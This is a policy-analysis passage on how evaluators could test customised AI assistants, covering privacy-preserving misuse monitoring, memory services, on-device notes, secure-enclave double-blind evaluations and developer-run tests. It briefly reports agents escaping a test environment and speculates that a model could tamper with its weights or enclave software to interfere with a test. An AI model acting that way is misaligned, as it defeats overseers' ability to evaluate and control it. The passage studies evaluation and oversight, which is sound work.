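On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Microsoft's platform was not yet supported.

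The customer's own employees can't directly read the stored records either. Exame reports that the customer holds the records in a protected format, and that they can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses. Anthropic may use this format to keep the model's raw reasoning from customers. Investigators at the customer presumably look up the flagged transcripts in the firm's other logs. Even a firm that wanted to help an evaluator might be unable to hand over its monitoring records in readable form.

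| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's with customer-held keys | Customer's cloud storage, with customer-held keys |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic, or Amazon and Google on their own platforms |
| What the customer gets | Full alert | Safety Case with transcript identifiers |
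| What the developer learns | Category and severity | An alert and monitoring metadata, without content |
| Last reported stage | Tests with early customers, August 2026 | Public beta, November 2026 |

The 30-day rule is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, none of them Opus models. Anthropic added the two most recent, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Eligible organisations can use the Fable models with full zero data retention for their internal applications until they move to the new system. This concession is hard to reconcile with the August claim that retention was essential. Anthropic limits the risk by choosing who qualifies, checking each incoming request and reserving the right to withdraw the arrangement.

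### Whether the developer needs the conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI now agree that a monitoring system needs some record of past activity, but in August they differed over who should hold the evidence. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. Anthropic has since largely moved to OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

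The case for letting the developer hold the conversations is strongest when the customer itself is misusing the model. If a company is planning an attack, sending it an alert warns the attacker. The developer can close the account based on its own alert, but it can't read the transcripts to learn what the attacker was trying to do or whether another customer is doing the same. Anthropic argued for retention partly because it helps connect activity across accounts. In their announcements, neither company explained how well its system would make those connections when each customer's conversations are stored separately.

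The new systems are better suited to cases of stolen credentials. A thief using a bank's account sends requests that each look ordinary on their own, and the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. The bank also knows which employees were at work and what they were supposed to be doing, so its staff may judge an alert better than a reviewer at Anthropic could, if it has enough people to read the alerts. Gogia thought that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it.

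Customers also have a security argument. A developer that keeps 30 days of conversations from hundreds of firms becomes a valuable target for thieves and an obvious one for litigants' demands. The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations excluded business customers, but a later plaintiff might contest that exclusion. For most regulated firms, customer-held storage seems better. Developers need the content much more from new or poorly vetted customers, so keeping the 30-day rule for them would be reasonable.

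### What the new systems could offer evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems in which software can search a company's conversations for a pattern while no employee of the developer reads them. An external evaluator could use the same design by writing a classifier that looks for answers an assistant would once have refused to give. The monitoring software would run the classifier over the stored records and return only the counts to the evaluator. These counts would help show how often adapted instances have already become less safe in real use, which tests of the base model can't show.

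Neither announcement offers this. The alerts go to the customer and, in reduced form, to the developer, but not to any regulator or outside evaluator.

The stored records might even support an active test. Each stored prompt contains the notes the application loaded for that question. Software could resend the prompt to the base model with a test question at the end, which would recreate the text part of the instance as it was at that moment. For the invented drug-discovery firm, 30 days of prompts would contain the notes that the chemists' questions had called up that month, but not all eight months of notes. The test would also have to run the firm's adapter.

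A sample drawn this way would not represent all users. Only eligible business customers can join, the systems don't cover consumer accounts, and customers can choose which of Anthropic's controls to switch on. The results might describe large banks well but reveal almost nothing about private users.

A regulator might try to compel such a test by ordering Anthropic to add an evaluator's classifier to its scanning software, which already has permission to decrypt the records. Ordering Anthropic to hand over the records wouldn't help, since Anthropic can't read them. On Bedrock, the order would have to go to Amazon. The European Commission's power to test models probably doesn't cover customers' records. A customer that objected could also withdraw its key, so in practice the customer would have to agree to the test.

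Before approving an evaluator's classifier, a bank would want to know exactly what the software can send out. In both systems, the developer's inability to see the content depends on software that reads all of it and passes on very little, so "cannot look" is a slight exaggeration. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that encryption and hardware that proves which software it is running give stronger guarantees than a written policy, and that outsiders can audit these guarantees. Tetali also lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. A bank that has approved one version of the classifier would need some way to stop anyone from replacing it with a version that copies out the transcripts.

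## Memory held by other companies and on users' own devices

OpenAI and Anthropic could build their monitoring systems because they control the services that answer most of their customers' requests. They don't control a memory store that another company runs, notes that an agent writes to a laptop, or a copy of an open-weight model on a firm's own machines. An evaluator who wants to test one of these must first find out who holds it, and the holder may not know which model uses it.

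Nobody appears to have published figures on how common these arrangements are, and some would be hard to count. Letta makes software for agents with long-term memory. According to Letta's *Self-hosting*, people can run an agent on their own device without a Letta account, so the company may not know how many such agents exist.

### How a memory service fits into a request

After a useful exchange, the customer's application sends the conversation to Mem0, an independent memory service. A language model extracts facts, decisions and preferences, and Mem0 removes duplicates and stores the rest. By default, it does not keep the transcript. Before the assistant's next answer, the application sends Mem0 a search query. Mem0 ranks the stored memories by similarity of meaning, shared words, and links to people or places, and the application chooses which ones to put in the prompt.

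The stored memories alone therefore don't determine what the model reads. If a user says she has moved from Austin to Seattle, Mem0 can add the new fact and leave the old one in place. The assistant may then see either city or both, depending on what the search returns and which results the application passes to the model.

Zep, another memory service, also takes in business data such as customer records, emails, bills and Slack conversations. According to Zep's *Retrieving context*, its standard method uses the four latest messages as a query, searches everything in the user's store and returns a block of text for the prompt. The method includes too much rather than risk missing something, and relies on the model to ignore what is irrelevant.

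Letta also runs the agent. Letta's *Memory Blocks* describes how the company's software assembles each prompt from the stored state and lets several agents share one piece of memory. Letta says its software works with every model provider, so one agent could use Claude in the morning and an OpenAI model in the afternoon, and neither developer would see the agent's exchanges with the other's model.

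If the developer runs the model itself, it receives the retrieved text with each request but not the memory store the text came from. The developer may not recognise the text as memory. A request that uses Anthropic's memory tool names the tool, but a block of memory text from Zep can arrive as part of an ordinary message. Mem0 may not know which model will receive the memories it returns.

A second developer may also see some of the material, because the memory service needs a language model to extract the facts. Zep's *Bring Your Own LLM (BYOM)* says customers can run this extraction through their own accounts with model vendors. An evaluator who wants to reproduce how the memories formed, as well as how the assistant uses them, would need that model too.

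A memory company's ability to hand over readable data depends on which service the customer bought. Zep offers a fully managed service, a managed service with the customer's own encryption keys, and a version that runs inside the customer's cloud account, where the customer holds both the data and the keys. Under the second option, Zep's automated services still decrypt data in routine use, according to Zep's *Bring Your Own Key (BYOK)*. If the customer withdraws permission, Zep can keep using a stored copy of a key for up to an hour. An order to Zep might therefore produce readable memories, but the customer could stop this by withdrawing permission. Zep also has a procedure for customer-approved investigations, with several sign-offs and an audit log. An evaluator with the customer's support could ask to use something similar.

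### Notes and skills on a laptop

Claude Code reads instruction files that people give it and also writes notes for itself. Anthropic turns note-writing on by default for sessions on a user's own machine. Claude saves notes about the user, corrections, current projects and where to find information. The notes are plain text files on that machine, and Claude Code doesn't copy them to the user's other computers. At the start of a conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is smaller, and Claude opens the other files when it needs them.

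Claude Code eventually deletes session transcripts, but it keeps notes until the user or Claude removes them. An evaluator may therefore find a note that makes the assistant behave badly after Claude Code has deleted the conversation that explains the note.

OpenClaw, an agent program that people run themselves, also keeps its memory in text files on the user's disk. A scheduled background process moves short-term notes that have proved useful into long-term memory. By default, OpenClaw uses OpenAI's service to turn text into vectors so that it can search notes by meaning. OpenAI may therefore process an agent's notes even when the agent's answers come from another company's model.

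Letta's software keeps the notes in a repository that records every saved edit, alongside an agent's own skill files, according to Letta's *MemFS*. This is unusually convenient for an evaluator, who could, with the user's permission, restore the agent's memory to its state on a given day, run a test, and then repeat it with an earlier version. But if the agent exists only on one machine, its user is responsible for backups, and the whole history could be lost with the laptop.

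Memory can be stored on a user's device while the model runs elsewhere. Letta's *Local setup* warns that prompts still go to OpenAI, Anthropic or whichever remote provider the user has connected. Only a user who also runs the model locally, with a program such as Ollama or llama.cpp, keeps the whole exchange on the machine.

### Models that run without their developer

Apple let app makers train LoRA adapters for the language model built into its devices. The training toolkit matched one version of that model, so app makers had to retrain their adapters when the model changed. Apple also had an entitlement, a form of permission, for apps that used adapters, so it could probably identify their makers. A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, apparently from Apple's staff, says support for adapters ends with version 27 of the operating system. Evaluators who want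 an existing adapter would ask the app's maker, which trained it and can supply a copy.

Nobody keeps a comparable list for open-weight models. A developer ordered to produce a firm's private version of its model can truthfully answer that it did not know the version existed.

Once an evaluator has found such a firm, though, testing may be easier than for any closed model. The firm can give white-box access to the whole instance on its own authority, subject to other people's rights in the data. It may need to hand over only an adapter, since the evaluator can download the base model. For a model with 20 billion parameters, an adapter 0.4% of that size has 80 million parameters, which take up about 160 megabytes at two bytes each.

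Good privacy advice will probably lead to more adaptation state being stored on users' devices. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features for encrypted messages process content on the user's device wherever possible. This protects users from the company that runs the service, but it means an evaluator can ask only the user for access.

| Arrangement | Who holds the adaptation state | What the model's developer sees | Whom to approach | Does that party know its role? |
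|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted memory service | Memory company | Retrieved text, if it runs the model itself | The customer, then the memory company | The customer does; the memory company may not know which model is involved |
| Memory software in the customer's own cloud | Customer | Retrieved text, if it runs the model itself | Customer | Yes |
| Notes and skills on a laptop | User or employer | Files the agent loads, if it runs the model itself | User or employer | Not always, since some programs save notes by default |
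| Adapter in a phone app | App maker, with copies on users' phones | Possibly which app makers had permission | App maker | Yes |
| Privately fine-tuned open-weight model | The firm that trained it | Nothing | That firm | Yes |

### When seeing the requests is enough

Memory can only change a hosted model's answer by changing the text the model receives, so one could argue that a developer that runs the model already sees everything that matters and doesn't need access to the memory store.

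This is largely right for an answer the model has already given. If the developer kept the full request and still has the same version of the model, it can resend the request with one note removed and compare the results. The developer can also catch misuse in progress. Some memory is included in every request. For example, Letta puts an agent's main memory files into every prompt, so a single complete request contains all of them.

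But an evaluator usually wants to ask something new, and a new question can retrieve notes that no earlier one did. In an invented example, a store contains 2,000 notes, each request retrieves 10, and the developer has kept 500 requests. If every note is equally likely to come up, the share the developer has seen is about

1 − (1 − 10/2,000)^500 ≈ 92%.

Real searches retrieve notes on common subjects more often. Suppose half the notes concern rare subjects and each of these has a 0.01% chance of appearing in a request, while each of the others has a 0.99% chance. The average request still retrieves 10 notes. After 500 requests, the developer has seen about 99% of the common notes but only 5% of the rare ones. A test question about an unusual toxic compound could easily depend on the rare notes the developer has not seen.

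The developer may also see much less than this. It keeps no requests under zero data retention, and it doesn't see requests processed by a host such as Amazon Bedrock. If a user switches between models, each developer sees a different sample of that user's requests. So the requests can often explain a past answer, but they are a poor basis for predicting how the assistant will handle a subject its user has rarely raised.

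### Four orders for one assistant

Suppose a regulator with all the legal powers it needs tries to assemble the drug-discovery firm's assistant from its parts. It gets only the weights from the model's developer, the adapter and any saved prompts from the cloud host, only the memory from the memory company, and the instruction files from the firm, which owns the laptops they are stored on.

To reproduce the assistant, the regulator needs the code and settings of the firm's application in addition to the four deliveries. The application controls what is searched for and which results enter the prompt. If the regulator's engineers write their own version, they may give the model 20 notes where the firm's application would have given it five, or leave out the record of the one synthesis that matters.

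The four deliveries will probably also date from different days, so the regulator could receive a combination of parts that no chemist ever used. To address this, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the model version, settings, retrieved material and other conditions that produced it. They note that the EU's AI Act points towards such a record but doesn't define one.

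Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. An assembled prompt is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logs it. Document stores and agents' memories last longer but keep changing, while weights and training data are the most stable. The ranking was meant for investigations after an incident, but it suggests that the regulator made its requests in the wrong order. The regulator should have first asked the firm to save its prompts and freeze the notes, because the developer's weights could have waited.

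The firm could also have spared the regulator most of this trouble by letting an evaluator question the assistant on a chemist's laptop.

### What the remedies would cost

A law could require memory services to preserve a store and supply a copy on request. The technical work looks manageable, at least for Zep, which has a function that copies all the data it holds on a user, partly for testing. But the company can't easily tell which customers' stores feed dangerous systems, and checking would mean reading all of them. Customers could also avoid the requirement by running the software themselves, which Mem0, Zep and Letta all allow, and the firms with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so.

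It is better to place the duty on deployers, because they know what they have assembled. Zep tells customers that if they want to trace an answer to its sources, their own application must keep the retrieval results. A law could require firms in dangerous fields to keep those results and the full prompt. Storage would cost very little. If 100 chemists each send 30 requests a day, each with 20,000 tokens of about four bytes, the log grows by 240 megabytes a day, or 60 gigabytes over 250 working days. The risk of theft is a bigger drawback, since the file would hold the firm's failed experiments, staff notes and legal questions in one place.

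Standard export formats would save evaluators work, but they don't guarantee that a copy behaves like the original. Letta's *Agent File* is a format for moving an agent between systems. Letta says that other programs would have to convert the file's contents and that some features have no equivalent elsewhere. The export also blanks out passwords and similar secrets, so some of the agent's tools may not work until someone supplies new credentials.

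OpenClaw's import function can copy Claude Code's notes word for word, but it puts them in a separate folder that the agent has to search. The new model may therefore never read an index that Claude Code loaded at the start of every conversation. An evaluator who relied on the imported copy could conclude that a harmful note had no effect when the model hadn't read it. A useful standard would have to record when each file loads, as well as what it contains.

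If an agent's notes are stored on a user's private laptop, the evaluator may only be able to get them by asking the user. This avoids the problem of access being split between companies, but the evaluator has to find willing users, and people who use an agent for something dangerous are unlikely to volunteer.

Testing the base model with simulated stores needs no user's permission. Evaluators could install the main memory programs, fill them with invented work histories, and measure how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after adding them. This would be a good use of public money, because a product's default settings affect everyone who doesn't change them. If one program's way of choosing notes makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, the evaluators can tell its maker, and a single change could fix many instances they have never seen. This test could not show that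 the drug-discovery firm's assistant is safe, because it would not include the firm's private results.

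## Testing inside secure enclaves

To include the firm's private results, an evaluator has to combine secrets from three owners on one machine: the developer's weights, the firm's adapter and notes, and the evaluator's own questions, which lose their value once a developer trains on them. None of the three wants to share its part with the others. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

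A secure enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. In principle, all three owners could send their secrets into an enclave, let software they approved run the test, and get back only the result.

### How an enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read the data in its memory while a program is using it. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who copied the memory would get nothing readable. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

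The owners also need to know what the software inside will do, because a program could read their secrets and send them elsewhere. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does. The chip then signs the list of hashes. This signed report, called hardware attestation, shows exactly which software the enclave has loaded. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a report came from a genuine chip.

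A hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code into an identical file with an identical hash. An evaluator can then read the source code, or rely on someone who has, and use the hash to confirm that the enclave is running that program. The chip's firmware is closed, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

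*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks each owner makes before releasing any data. The owner sends the enclave a fresh random number and asks for a report that includes it, which rules out an old report. The owner then checks the report's signature, compares every hash with the value it expects, and sends no data if any hash is wrong. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created at start-up, which the owner uses to encrypt its data so that only that enclave can read it.

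The software also has to restrict what leaves the enclave. Its builders disable remote login and block every outgoing message except the agreed result. Once the result is sent, the enclave shuts down and the key that encrypts its memory disappears.

Some of the code may itself be secret, because the program that runs a model can reveal the model's design, and an evaluator's scoring code can reveal the evaluator's methods. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. A function that adds two matrices would be on the list because it can't send data anywhere.

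### What the pilots tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial of the method, which the UK institute and Anthropic ran in 2024 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with data its users can't see. They used public stand-ins for the secret material: GPT-2, an old model, for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's questions. The test ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models, in Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the code.

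On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which the developer and the evaluators each had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first of its kind. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, running on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with reserve prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google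 DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

Trask and colleagues report no scores from either test, so the pilots are evidence that the procedure can run, but not that it finds faults an ordinary test would miss. The protection was also weaker than the design calls for. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders can't reproduce the operating system's builds, because each one takes a private signing key as an input. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services also sign and verify the attestation report. AVERI mainly wanted to keep its prompts out of Google's training data. The enclave makes an accidental leak of that kind much less likely, but a deliberate one by Google would be harder to rule out.

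The published account of the Google pilots also describes no way to check that the tested model is the one people use. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that does this. After a test, one enclave publishes a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. A second enclave, which serves the public, compares its own model's hash with that record and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with proof that it came from the tested model.

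Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors. They tested a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model generated 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside one, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. They report a lower figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, and using the enclave roughly doubled that cost.

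Enclaves on graphics chips have since made slowdown much less of an obstacle. Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the enclave slowed normal use by 6.7%, and by 33.4% when the testers also recorded the model's internal activity. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have a reason to present it well, but they explain the difference convincingly. The graphics chip computes at nearly full speed inside an enclave, and the delay comes from encrypting its traffic with the main processor. Normally the software saves a sequence of operations once and replays it with a single instruction for each token. To record internal activity, it sends the operations one at a time, which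 multiplies the encrypted messages.

That step-by-step mode is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, it lengthened a run from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds, and adding the enclave raised that to 2.114 seconds. An evaluator who has time for white-box testing therefore probably also has time to do it in an enclave.

### Adding the customer's data

None of these tests included a customer's adaptation state. The closest precedent Trask and colleagues mention is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform for testing medical AI on data that stays with the hospital. MedPerf has also run encrypted medical imaging models inside one of Google's enclaves. Its test material is patients' scans, whereas the drug-discovery firm's notes would be part of the system being tested. The encryption works the same way for both, but testing the firm's system would require the parties to agree on more.

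Suppose the firm invites an evaluator to measure how much more its assistant helps with dangerous chemistry than the base model does. The firm first has to freeze the instance. The memory company takes a snapshot of the notes, and the cloud host copies the adapter. At the same moment, the firm collects the instruction files, the planning program and the application that decides which notes enter a prompt. The developer identifies the exact version of the base model.

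Next, the owners exchange mock versions of their secrets. The developer could offer a small public model behind the same interface, and the firm could write invented notes in the right format. The evaluator uses these to write and debug the test. All three then review the code and agree on exactly what may leave the enclave.

Someone has to rent the machine and launch the enclave. Under OpenMined's procedure, that party's only special power is to switch the enclave off. If the cloud host isn't also the model's developer, it is a sensible choice for this role because it already stores the base model and the adapter.

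Each owner checks the attestation report for itself and then sends its part. The adapter should go directly from the host to the enclave, because the dimensions of its matrices reveal the width of the model's layers, which the developer may want to keep secret. Inside the enclave, the software puts each question to the base model alone and then to the complete assistant. It restores the frozen notes after every question so no question affects the next. The scoring code marks both sets of answers, and the enclave releases two scores and shuts down.

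| Party | What it contributes | What it learns | What stays hidden if the enclave works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and the code that runs them | That a test took place; the scores, if the others agree | Questions, notes, adapter, answers |
| Firm | Notes, instruction files, application, permission to use the adapter | Both scores | Weights, questions |
| Evaluator | Questions and scoring code | Both scores | Weights, notes, individual answers |
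| Cloud host | The machine; stored copies of the weights and adapter | Size and timing of transfers | Questions, answers, the full set of notes |
| Memory company | Snapshot of the notes | That the firm asked for a copy | Everything the others send |

The developer, the firm and the evaluator all have to consent to the test. The memory company and the host can act on the firm's instructions, although the host would also need the developer's permission to use the weights for the test. A partner company that shared results in confidence may have to agree too. Encryption doesn't remove the firm's data protection duties, because the test still uses the chemists' personal data.

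Much of this is unproven. The Google pilots didn't test approval by three owners, retrieval of notes inside the enclave, or an adapter and a base model from different owners. The firm would also face a harder decision than AVERI did about code it can't inspect, because the developer's hidden code would handle eight months of the firm's research. Schnabl and colleagues run untrusted code in a sandbox, a compartment with no direct access to the rest of the system. The firm could require a sandbox that passes answers only to the scoring code.

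Legal agreements and code review would probably take longer than the computing. Trask and colleagues say these are now the main bottleneck, and their pilots involved fewer owners than this test would.

### Results that give secrets away

In the AILuminate pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's responses and graded them by hand. An evaluator can't do this with the drug-discovery firm's assistant, because an answer might include an unpublished synthesis from the notes, so the scoring has to happen inside the enclave. Simple code can mark multiple-choice answers, but free text needs a more capable grader. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a proposal posted on an AI discussion forum, would run an open-source language model in an enclave to read the material in an auditor's place. Everyone could verify which model read the material, and no person would see it.

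But an automatic grader makes mistakes, and nobody can look at the hidden answers to find them. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a similar problem in a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI. An outside evaluator wrote searches for three common biological agents, and EleutherAI ran them on more than 200,000 private documents that the evaluator could not read. Of the documents flagged, 79% were relevant for one soil bacterium but only 11% for a respiratory virus, and the virus search still missed 40% of the relevant documents. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure the accuracy of their methods before running them on hidden data. In the chemistry test, the evaluator could try the grader on the base model's answers, which contain none of the firm's information.

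EleutherAI also inspected the results and released only a summary. The drug-discovery firm would want the same right, but could use it to suppress a bad score. A fairer rule would let the firm object only if a result reveals a secret, and have an independent reviewer decide each objection.

Releasing less information about the results limits how much can leak. If a test has 600 questions, a list of which ones the assistant got right can carry up to 600 bits of information. A single total has 601 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 601, or about 9.2 bits. But even one bit can be valuable. If the scoring code gave full marks whenever the notes mentioned a particular compound, a competitor could learn from the score what the firm is working on. Someone acting for the firm therefore has to read the scoring code, so the evaluator can't keep all of its methods secret.

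Adding random noise to results works well for groups of firms but not for one. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes enclaves that produce statistics with differential privacy, a method that adds enough noise to hide any one contributor's effect. If *n* firms each have a score between 0 and 100, one firm can change the average by at most 100/*n* points. A standard version of the method adds noise with a standard deviation of

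√2 × 100/(*n*ε),

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and 1,000 firms, the noise is about 0.14 points, which would barely affect a survey of how far adaptation has weakened refusals. With one firm, it is about 141 points, more than the whole scale. A survey can therefore protect each firm almost completely, but a useful test of a single firm's assistant has to reveal something about that firm.

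### Large models and agents that need tools

The H100 in Google's pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1 needs about 744 gigabytes, so nine such chips would not hold it. Pour Demain tested GLM-5.1 on eight larger chips, which is good evidence that a test can use several at once. Models with trillions of parameters may need many linked machines, and Trask and colleagues list encrypted connections between them as the next milestone. The report on the 2024 trial warned that the timing of traffic between chips could reveal details of a model's design. These look like engineering problems. The drug-discovery firm's adapter and notes would add very little to the load.

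Agents are harder to test in an enclave because it protects secrets partly by blocking outside connections, which many agents need. The firm's planning program can run inside, but if the assistant looks up a compound in an online database, the search may reveal what the firm is developing. The evaluator could instead load a copy of the database, or recorded replies to the searches it expects from the assistant. For questions about dangerous chemistry, an offline copy of the scientific literature is probably good enough. For an assistant whose main job is to browse the web and write to other companies' systems, the enclave would make the test much less realistic.

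An agent might also try to interfere with the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their test environment in July. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its weights or the software around it, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the test would halt. This is doubtful because the chip measures each layer of software only as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after an outsider had received the signed hash. A model that gained the same control might be able to do this too.

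The customer's files create a related risk. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues that a security review found in WhatsApp's enclave service, eight of them serious. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking its measurements, so a malicious insider could have used them to run unapproved code. The drug-discovery firm's skill files would also arrive after the first measurement, and some contain scripts. The enclave should hash these files before opening them and run the scripts in a sandbox.

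### Whether the copy matches the assistant in use

Attestation can show which files entered an enclave, but not whether they are the ones the chemists use. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* about programs that collect data from the web. A trusted computer can confirm that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining. In the EleutherAI demonstration, OpenMined left it for future work to prove that the search had used the promised data.

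The drug-discovery firm could delete its most worrying notes the night before the snapshot or submit an older adapter. The evaluator could make this harder by choosing when the snapshot happens and giving no warning. The memory company would then sign and date the notes, and the host would do the same for the adapter. Both have less reason to cheat than the firm does, although the firm is their customer. Nobody outside the firm can vouch for the files on its laptops. The evaluator could also ask the live assistant some harmless questions and check that the enclave copy answers them similarly.

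The hash check in *Attestable Audits* would work for the weights and for an adapter that rarely changes, but not for the notes, because the first new note changes the hash. The design also starts every user's session in a fresh enclave with nothing in memory, to keep one person's prompts from reaching another, so it can't support an assistant that remembers earlier sessions.

A test of the frozen copy can therefore show only how the assistant behaved with the notes it had on one day, and an assistant's behaviour can change quickly, as it did in the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues. However, an enclave makes repeated tests easier, because once everyone has approved the code and the output rules, the firm can send a new snapshot each week and run the same test without another long review. That would be a major advantage over a visit by inspectors, since reviewing and approving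 the code took most of the time in the 2024 trial.

### Whom the parties still have to trust

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. That protection is much weaker when one company fills both roles. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) makes this criticism of Apple's cloud AI service, where Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. In a test with three owners, the chip maker should preferably not be one of them, and each owner should check the attestation report with its own software.

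Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. They acknowledge that this puts confidentiality at greater risk, because one broken enclave can leak the data. Suppose each kind of enclave has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. With three kinds, the chance that at least one leaks the data is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, while the chance that all three give a false result is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The firm would probably prefer one well-chosen enclave, but an evaluator certifying an assistant as safe might want all three.

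Researchers have also published physical attacks on enclave hardware. These attacks and the WhatsApp findings are reasons to have outsiders inspect each system before anyone uses it for sensitive work. Even so, using an enclave with some known weaknesses is probably safer for the firm than giving an evaluator a plain copy of the notes on a laptop.

### Why an enclave still needs willing parties

In OpenMined's procedure, the code runs only after every party has approved it, so each owner in a three-party test has a veto. Secure enclaves weaken the argument that a test would expose the developer's weights or the firm's research, but they don't address other reasons to refuse. A developer may fear a damaging score, and the drug-discovery firm may prefer not to learn that its assistant could help a poisoner, because it might then have to restrict a tool its chemists rely on.

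A regulator could still use enclaves to answer objections. If a developer told the European Commission that outside testers might steal its weights, the Commission could propose an enclave and ask what objection remained. The Commission has no similar power over the firm's adapter and notes. An enclave removes one good reason for refusing a test, but it doesn't oblige an owner to take part.

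## Tests run by the developer and how to check the results

An owner that won't send its secrets to an enclave may still agree to run a test on its own machines and report the result. For a consumer assistant, that owner is usually the developer, which can load a user's memories into the model without showing them to outsiders. The hypothetical drug-discovery firm would run the test on its assistant itself.

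People often confuse three arrangements between developers and evaluators. In a commissioned test, the evaluator designs the test and the developer runs it. In a methodology review, the developer designs and runs its own test, and the evaluator examines how the developer did this. In a developer attestation, the developer formally states that something is true, and the evaluator has no test to examine.

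| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned test | Results of its own test | That the developer used the right instances and the agreed set-up, and reported every result |
| Methodology review | The developer's account of its methods, with some evidence | That the account is accurate and leaves out no unfavourable test |
| Developer attestation | A written answer | That the developer knows the answer and gives it honestly |

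The set-up matters because a developer can lower a score without falsifying any answers. OpenAI calls the software around a model its harness and says it affects how a system uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. If the developer's test program retrieves fewer notes than the real product does, the report may accurately describe an assistant that differs from the one people use.

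One advantage of commissioned tests over ordinary black-box access is that a developer can take white-box measurements for an evaluator and return the results without releasing the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover latent risks.

### How Anthropic's usage-data pilot worked

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. The groups did not read any conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

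The groups wrote questions for a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers every question about it. The software counts the answers to questions with fixed answers. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers into categories, and Claude writes a short description of each category. The software drops categories with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers receive only the descriptions and the counts.

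Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude's consumer app, and METR studied about 250,000 from Claude Code. The conversations dated from April and May and came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. The Claude Code conversations came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

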